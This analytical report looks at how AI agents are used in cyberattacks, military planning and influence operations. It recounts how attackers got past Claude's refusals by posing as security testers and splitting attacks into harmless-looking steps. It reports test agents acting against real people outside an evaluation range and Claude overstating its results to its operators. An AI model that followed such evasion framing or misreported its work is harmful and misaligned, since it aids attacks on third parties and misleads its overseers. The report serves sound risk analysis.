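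OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

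In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular tested models on finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. The difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, since both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. In a separate set of multi-step attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% but far below the perfect score on the Zero Energy range. A single range is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model would succeed elsewhere.

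Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But equal scores are just as consistent with both models being dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will find it difficult to make agents better at programming without also making them better at hacking.

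### What an attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, and the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These figures cover only the cost of using the model. A real attacker would also have to gain initial access, run servers that investigators couldn't trace, and use whatever the agent stole. Even so, $168 would buy very little of a skilled hacker's time.

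Agents also reduce the skill that an attacker needs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on capture-the-flag challenges that the research organisation RAND had earlier given to human participants. With eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

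### Industrial equipment

Despite its name, Zero Energy is a simulated company network, not a power station.

AISI's evidence on operational technology comes from Cooling Tower, the range that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. The model started with access to the network, as it did on The Last Ones.

A more realistic test would include physical equipment. The US energy laboratory NLR runs a test range that combines grid-scale hardware with simulation, according to its *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range*. NLR also studies how attackers could use AI to plan and carry out attacks on energy systems. An agent tested on this kind of range might reach the control computers easily but have every command defeated by protective relays, a result that a software-only range could miss.

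### Nobody fighting back

No published test appears to have had an agent attack a network while people defended it. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with live defenders. They explain that such tests are rare because they are complicated and expensive to build, and because the result depends on how good the defenders are.

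AISI's early ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of prompting defenders to throw the attacker out. An agent that never failed on the undefended range would then finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32), though a capable agent would presumably be more careful if alarms had consequences. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 shorter challenges at least once, but only some of these test evasion, while others cover network attacks and finding flaws.

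Defenders must also notice an intrusion in time, but companies typically take ten days to detect one, far longer than 15 hours. The NCSC says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for all organisations.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in a July test acted against real people outside the range. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it resumed most testing around the start of October, with stricter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run.

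### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards give little protection once a model is open-weight, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. AISI's tests with the safeguards off are closer to how attackers would use such a model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC names cheap open models as one reason attacks cost less.

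AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skill by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it found in 2025. If the newer estimate held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight model should have matched it between August and November. By the same estimate, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, between March and June 2027.

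That projection could easily be wrong. AISI based it on progress up to February 2026 and warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The arithmetic of scale

A short calculation quantifies Zhuo and colleagues' point about cheap, repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for real networks.

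| Chance of success per target | 5 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With a 2% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 targets has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one, and breaks into two on average. At $168 an attempt, the campaign costs $16,800, or $8,400 per success. A ransomware gang could make a good profit on that. The odds are much worse for a state that wants to shut down a particular country's grid, because there may be only five companies worth attacking, which would give it about a 10% chance of breaking into at least one.

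Real attempts are correlated, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and many targets run the same software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has found a method that works on a fifth of all targets, and a 90% chance that it has found nothing useful. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one break-in among 100 targets falls from 87% to about 10%. If the method works, though, the attacker gets into about 20 targets at once. This pattern is worse for infrastructure, because neighbouring utilities can help each other through one failure much more easily than through 20.

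Earlier attacks can also make later ones easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore be easier to attack again.

Detection has the opposite effect if it ends the whole campaign, for instance because the AI company closes the attacker's account or the first victims warn everyone else. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The chance of at least one success then cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), however many targets there are. With *p* at 2% and *d* at 5%, that limit is 29%. With *d* at 1%, an attacker with 100 targets still has a 64% chance of at least one success.

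After a failed attempt, one of the main ways a campaign can end is that a company closes the attacker's account. An attacker using an open-weight model has no such account. Victims can still stop the campaign by sharing what they saw, but a small water utility may not notice the failed attempt.

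## How governments and propagandists use agents today

When an AI company closes a customer's account for misuse, it sometimes publishes a report on what the customer was doing. These reports are the best public evidence of how states use agents for purposes other than hacking, and most of them concern propaganda. Armed forces also use agents but reveal little beyond plans and announcements, and foreign ministries reveal even less.

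### Battle management in the United States

The US Department of War (2026), known until September 2025 as the Department of Defense, set out its plans for agents in a strategy memo on 9 January. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Enterprise Agents, is for office work. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

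Agent Network has since moved past planning, though it is not yet in routine use. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an undated press release, announces its launch with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision. The agents still influence which options commanders consider.

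The January memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. The department wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and a special board can waive any requirement that is not in law. The models in Payne's nuclear crisis game behaved very differently from one another, so a month may be too short to learn how a new model changes a military agent. The department does promise to test Agent Network rigorously.

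According to Rickli and Knappe, the US military chose wartime targets in Iran with the help of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that includes the language model Claude. The model proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates and ranked by importance, and the military struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. However, the model may have been part of a fixed workflow rather than an agent.

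A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. At that rate, the value of human approval depended on how many officers were checking targets and how long they had for each one. The rate alone doesn't prove that anyone approved targets carelessly, because many officers can review them at the same time.

Thunderforge, a planning project, is closer to a true agent system but is still a prototype. The Pentagon hired Scale AI in March 2025 to build agents that test military plans in simulated wargames and refine them. The department has also awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth $200 million each to develop agents for national security work. These contracts are not evidence that officers rely on agents. Rickli and Knappe conclude that many uses of agents remain experimental.

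### Chinese military projects

Evidence about China comes mostly from procurement documents and developers' descriptions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the military wants systems to anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for the Chinese military's lack of combat experience. Several requests are for deepfake tools. The requests show what the military planned to acquire, and it may never have received a working product.

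Some systems exist, at least as prototypes or products. Defense One (2025) describes Aiwu LLM+, which a laboratory at a university of the People's Armed Police developed to help plan tasks inside command systems. The Chinese military expects such AI to give commands information and speed up commanders' decisions, which implies that commanders still make them. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a product from the company DataExa that coordinates several agents, runs military simulations and proposes strategies. A developer's description of a product doesn't show that any military unit depends on it.

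The best evidence of regular use is in intelligence analysis. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's language models in early 2025 and is likely using them for intelligence. The judgement about intelligence use relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and that system may not be an agent.

Two widely reported Chinese demonstrations are weaker evidence than they appear. Rickli and Knappe mention a university team that reportedly used DeepSeek to produce 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds. That figure shows how fast the scenarios were produced, but not whether they were realistic. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. The drones divided tasks among themselves, but software much simpler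 than a language model can do that.

### Diplomacy

The sources cited here contain no documented case of a foreign ministry using an agent to prepare for or conduct a real negotiation, though diplomats may well use AI to draft and summarise documents, as other office workers do. In the Belfer Center essay, McMahon proposed avatars of foreign leaders for rehearsing negotiations but conceded that the technology might be far off. ChatGPT played Russia for NATO attachés, but only in a wargame.

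The closest documented case is a covert operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its models. The operator ran a Claude-based persona called "Deadshot", and Anthropic linked the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Across hundreds of sessions, a file of standing instructions gave the persona the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world.

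The operator used Deadshot to write testimony on the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council, with restrictions to keep both speeches from mentioning the Emirates. Deadshot also compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about the testimony, because its overview refers to delivery in a live session, while in the case study Anthropic says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. A person set the mission, and Claude produced documents for other people to use.

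### How a swarm differs from a troll factory

The Deadshot case was part of an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion in another country. States have long paid people to run such operations from troll factories, where staff post under false names. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of agents could replace much of this labour. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms.

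Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to distrust their electoral commission. Its agents map who talks to whom online and pick out groups that might be receptive, such as a veterans' forum. Each agent plays a person who would fit in there, with a photograph, a life story and a record of past conversations. It spends weeks chatting about other things before it raises doubts about the commission. Other agents like the posts and reply to them, so that real members think the view is common. The agents record which messages get a response, then reuse them and share them with each other.

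In a troll factory, people do all of this, so every additional account or language costs more in wages. Staff also tend to repeat themselves to save time, which makes their accounts easier to catch, because platforms find fake accounts partly by looking for groups that behave suspiciously alike. Agents can give each persona its own slang and posting hours, which makes that method less reliable.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to improve their messages by running millions of small experiments. This would require a large audience, so a swarm that few people see will improve its messages slowly, even if it writes them quickly. To tell reliably whether a new wording raises the share of viewers who respond from 1% to 1.2%, an operator needs about 43,000 views of each version. Even detecting a doubling, from 1% to 2%, takes about 2,300 views of each. Both figures assume a 5% false-positive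 rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll factory, had trouble reaching a wide audience. In its 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slow pace of human labour. But a campaign whose posts keep reaching the same few people won't gain much by writing more of them. Agents would help more if they were good at getting accepted into new communities, which is much harder to automate than writing.

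Nobody has publicly documented a swarm of this kind at work. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement.

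### Campaigns that AI companies have exposed

The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 fit this expectation. Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6. The table covers ten of the campaigns. Anthropic reported the first six and OpenAI the other four.

| Campaign | Scale | Category |
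|---|---|---|
| "Deadshot", linked to Emirati officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| "Viktor", linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | More than 500 social media channels searched for information on people in Iran | 2 |
| French advertising agency working for paying clients | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles in some 20 languages | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts on X | 2 |
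| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Content in six languages | 3 |
| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | 4 |
| Rybar, a Russian network | 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel | Top of 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles in African news media | 53 articles under the name of an apparently invented scholar | Low 4 |
| "International Burke Institute", a think tank promoted from Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
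| Chinese campaign against US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons on X | 1 |

In most of these campaigns, people used a model as a writer, translator or programmer. Viktor, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), comes closest to an agent running a campaign. Members of the network shared one agent platform, with memory files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. This let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

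The MEK-linked operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. But the network also had human editors, managers and a committee that approved content, so even this campaign was far from autonomous.

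### Why most campaigns get little attention

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign with thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff. According to an operator's own records, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. ChatGPT refused to help the same operator plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The smear campaign apparently went ahead anyway, but none of the videos that OpenAI found on its YouTube channel had more than four views.

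An account's follower count seems to affect how many views its posts get more than who or what wrote them. A member of the Rybar network used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57 views. This is only one batch, but the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so writing quality is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

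More elaborate use of AI has not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that combined several AI tools and made more short videos, yet its main account for African audiences had 172 followers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used Google's Gemini model for research and writing. Google had not found the resulting content in circulation and saw no breakthrough in what the campaigns could do.

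The campaigns that reached the most people used outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The station probably reached more Central Africans than a thousand fake accounts on X would have. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed.

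Low engagement may still understate the harm. AI companies sometimes shut down campaigns before the campaigns can build an audience, so some might have drawn more engagement if they had continued. The companies also see only part of the activity. Anthropic cannot see what an operation does once it goes live, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can monitor propagandists who run open-weight models on their own computers, as the Chinese units reportedly did.

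Some campaigns don't need a large audience. Chinese operators harassed dissidents with fake obituaries and thousands of false complaints to social media platforms, and claimed that some of their targets had gone quiet. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues believe the network mainly targets the software that collects training data for language models. If so, it could influence what chatbots tell millions of people who have never seen its websites.

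### Secrecy and binding decisions

None of the military documents, company reports or studies cited here describes an agent making a binding foreign-policy decision, such as accepting a treaty or ordering an attack. In the sources that describe the human role, people set the goal and decided what to do with the results.

This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because governments keep much of this work secret. The US strategy lists further AI projects in a classified annex, and the seven priority projects report their progress to senior officials each month. Chinese state television chooses which military tests to show. Foreign ministries have good reason to hide how they prepare for negotiations, since a rival who knew which model they used could practise against it. Published accounts therefore probably exaggerate how well the announced systems work and leave out some that governments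 already use.

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that agents have not committed states to treaties than that they have not retaliated against hackers. A treaty requires another government's consent, and many also need a legislature's approval, so an agent would have difficulty committing a state to one unnoticed. A government that let an agent strike back at hackers could keep this secret much more easily.

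## Cyberattacks that people have carried out with agents

Hacking leaves more public evidence than military planning or diplomacy, because victims call in investigators and security companies publish what they find. Both governments and criminals have used agents to break into networks. People intended the attacks described below, unlike the incidents in which agents being tested attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack.

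### The Claude Code campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

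The attackers first had to get around Claude's training, which makes it refuse to help with hacking. They told Claude they worked for security companies and that it was testing a client's defences. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Most of their tools were standard security-testing programs that anyone can download.

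A person started each attack by giving Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, worked out how to exploit one and wrote a report, which a person read before deciding whether to go ahead. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network and made the final decision on what data to take. Claude kept notes throughout, so a person could resume an attack days later.

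Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it measured this. In one of its two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. If the operator's time rose in step with Claude's, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples. But they used that time to decide whom to attack, how far to go and what to steal, so the agent was still a tool of the state that used it.

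Claude also often overstated its results to its operators, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers had to check every result carefully, which it calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Two to ten minutes seems too short to check hours of work, so either the checking took longer than the examples suggest or the attackers skipped much of it.

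If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its targets. That is a very rough guide to how often an agent supervised by skilled people can break into a real network. Some of the targets made chemicals, but the systems that Anthropic describes are databases, user accounts and other parts of office networks.

When this account came out, some outside security researchers doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Others complained that Anthropic had left out technical indicators, such as the network addresses the attackers used, which security companies normally share so that other organisations can search their own records. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence for attributing the campaign to China.

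The doubts about Claude's ability look weaker now that newer models have completed long attacks on AISI's ranges. The complaint about missing evidence is still valid, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% to 90% figure or the attribution. In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed that Claude had invented findings and that there were few break-ins, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat might have left out.

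### From an AI-built exploit to unattended break-ins

Google's threat researchers investigate attacks on many companies' products as well as misuse of Google's own models. They published three reports in 2026 that show attackers relying on AI for more and more of their work.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped them.

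Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google argues that a model also helped find the flaw, because it was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which ordinary scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. The case does not show that an agent carried out an attack.

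In the September report, a criminal used several agents working together to build and launch a large operation to steal login credentials in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud systems to deploy the agents. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder in the same report who switched on a victim's AI services and requested more graphics processors, which makes the victim pay for the attack. The speed of the credential operation's launch is little indication of how much it stole.

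*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system from Google's November report that Google named exploit_agent. The system monitors widely used software for security fixes. When a maker releases one, it compares the code before and after, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion.

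A security fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is. Attackers have long studied fixes to find flaws, but the work was slow, which gave their victims some time to install the fix. The worm that Guan and colleagues built had already exploited newly published flaws in a laboratory. Attackers used exploit_agent to do something similar to real websites, so an organisation that waits for a monthly maintenance day to install fixes now takes a much bigger risk than before.

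"No human in the loop" describes only the steps from a new fix to a break-in. People built exploit_agent and gave it access to AI models, and presumably they also decided what to do with the stolen data. The targets may also have been easy, since a small publisher's website is much less protected than the network AISI built for Zero Energy.

### ARTEX

Unlike exploit_agent, which one group of hackers ran, ARTEX is available to anyone. A developer called "Autumn-27" released it free in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that a user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among specialised agents. It needs very little human involvement after that.

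ARTEX is scaffolding without a model, so the user connects it to one. It works with Claude and GPT, but attackers have mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their low cost, their abilities and their apparent lack of safeguards when a user describes an attack as a security test.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI lists victims or targets in finance, government, defence, energy, health care, telecommunications and several other sectors. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they first targeted the victim. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

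The FBI also singles out an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells a cloud backup service. The original alert says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream customers' accounts, but the version JC Post reprinted six days later in *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to that many. The later wording is probably a correction, and the difference matters because an attempted sign-in may do no harm.

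Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and withdrew it on 8 October. By then other people had copied it, and someone was selling a commercial version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool, so the withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. The count includes panels that belong to researchers and legitimate testers, not only attackers.

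The FBI's alert also includes a rare report of a defence stopping an agent. ARTEX tried to move to the servers that control a network's user accounts, and security software blocked it. AISI has not tested agents against this kind of defence on its ranges. However, ARTEX may have been using a cheap DeepSeek model in this attempt, and a stronger model might have got around the block.

### Attacks on infrastructure

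On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning about ARTEX to cover attack agents in general. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026, I-120526-PSA), reports campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official name for all AI.

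The notice does not name the victims or attackers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations.

Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November, after seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold that people or agents could use later. Martin writes that ARTEX was the framework getting the most attention. ARTEX was also reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

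A power company counts as infrastructure in these warnings whether attackers reach its switches or only its payroll, so the warnings are easy to misread. The FBI describes techniques for attacking websites, cloud accounts and office networks. The warnings show that agents have attacked organisations that run essential services, but not that they have interfered with operational technology. Losing access to a hospital's records could still be serious, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed.

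The attack on the Mexican water utility is still the best public example of how close an attacker using AI has come to industrial controls. The attacker found a gateway to the controls with Claude's help but couldn't log in. PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'* covers another case, which US agencies reported in a joint advisory in August. Attackers were studying Siemens industrial controllers in the United States and used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. A person could have run those scripts, so they are evidence of AI assistance but not necessarily of an agent.

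Attackers have caused more damage to industrial processes with simpler methods. Digital Watch's *US agencies warn of cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure systems* describes an April advisory about intruders who scanned the internet for industrial controllers, connected to them and manipulated them. Several victims suffered disruption and financial losses. The intruders could do this because owners had left the controllers open to the internet, and the account doesn't mention AI. Agents could make such attacks more common, because they are good at repetitive work like scanning for exposed equipment. They would still have to learn how each site is set up.

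Agents are also easy to blame for failures they didn't cause. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's alert on ARTEX, Microsoft 365 went down, US aviation authorities grounded flights for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to the tool. Officials later attributed most of the disruptions to technical problems.

### States and criminals

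The main cases differ a good deal in who carried them out and how much the attackers left to the agent.

| Case | Attackers | Targets | Known harm | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations | Stolen data from a handful of them | Chose targets and approved major steps |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Criminals | Users of a web administration tool | None known | Planned the attack |
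| Six-hour operation, September 2026 | A criminal | Holders of login credentials | Misuse of a company's cloud systems and credential theft on an unclear scale | Gave the agents their instructions |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Russian speakers; Google named no group or state | Mainly French websites | Stolen data | Built and set up the system |
| ARTEX, since August 2026 | Criminals and states | Organisations in many sectors | Data on 67,000 people in South Korea, among other thefts | Set goals, chose targets and supervised |

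The dates for the three Google cases are those of its reports, not of the attacks.

A criminal who attacks thousands of websites can let an agent run unattended, because a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A spy who wants to stay inside a foreign ministry's network for years has much more to lose if an agent sets off an alarm. States will therefore probably require more human approval than criminals do, at least for espionage. The Claude Code campaign fits this expectation, since people approved the steps most likely to expose the operation. But the newer cases used newer models, so attackers may be removing approval steps only because agents have improved.

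Other state-linked groups are experimenting with agents. Google reported in May that a suspected Chinese group had used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. North Korea's APT45 had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Otto mentions a third group, linked to China, that was building an automated attack framework, probably for spying. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google said in September that so many groups of both kinds now use AI that defenders should expect it in future attacks.

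The language an attacker uses is a poor guide to whether a state is involved. Google attributes exploit_agent to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but Russian-speaking criminals are common. One of exploit_agent's scripts deleted back doors that rival attackers had left on a victim's server. That looks like competition between criminals, although spies also have reasons to keep other intruders out.

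Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whom it does not link to the Chinese government. The hacker used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to an agent that ran on DeepSeek. The agent found targets, collected tools and began attacks by itself, but the hacker got the only confirmed results by exploiting flaws manually.

ARTEX makes it harder to tell state hackers from criminals, because both can download the same free program and leave no custom tools for investigators to recognise.

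### Are the attacks new, or only faster?

Google calls the spread of agent frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. The NCSC agrees that agents let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker didn't already have.

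Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "new". The NCSC is referring to the flaws and hacking tools in the incidents it has seen, while Google is referring to who does the work and how quickly. Known methods can still create a new problem when attackers use them against many targets in a short time. The FBI adds that ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complicated attacks, so some attackers may be using old techniques for the first time.

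Google's May case is a partial exception to the NCSC's description, because the flaw was a zero-day. However, the exploit may never have reached a victim, and no agent used it. Many exploits that are produced quickly also don't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and Google thinks AI probably generated them.

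Automated attacks are also noisy. Google found that the attackers gave up stealth for speed, and the FBI describes sudden bursts of traffic and rapid changes to failed requests. This noise can help defenders if they respond quickly enough.

Suppose a security team takes a median of eight hours to act on an alert, and its response times follow an exponential distribution. If an agent always sets off an alert but needs only three hours to finish, the team stops it about 23% of the time (1 − 0.5^(3/8)). If a careful human intruder takes three days but sets off an alert only 30% of the time, the team stops the intruder about 30% of the time, so the intruder succeeds slightly less often than the agent. But if software isolates the affected machine within minutes of any alert, defenders stop nearly all the agents and still only 30% of the careful intruders.

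The FBI recommends this kind of automatic response, with people reviewing it afterwards. So the NCSC is right that familiar defences still work, provided they take effect without waiting for a person. If staff have to read alerts in the morning before anything is done, security software protects an organisation much less than it did against slower attackers.

There is some evidence that attackers are exploiting more flaws overall. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with monthly averages of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, the probability of 22 or more in a month would be about 0.2%. But they tend to come in clusters, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

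In early November, British officials were still reporting that exploitation had not risen to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. By comparison, 22 exploited zero-days is very few. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nevertheless expected attacks to increase sharply, because attackers could now find weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years.

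### What companies and agencies can see

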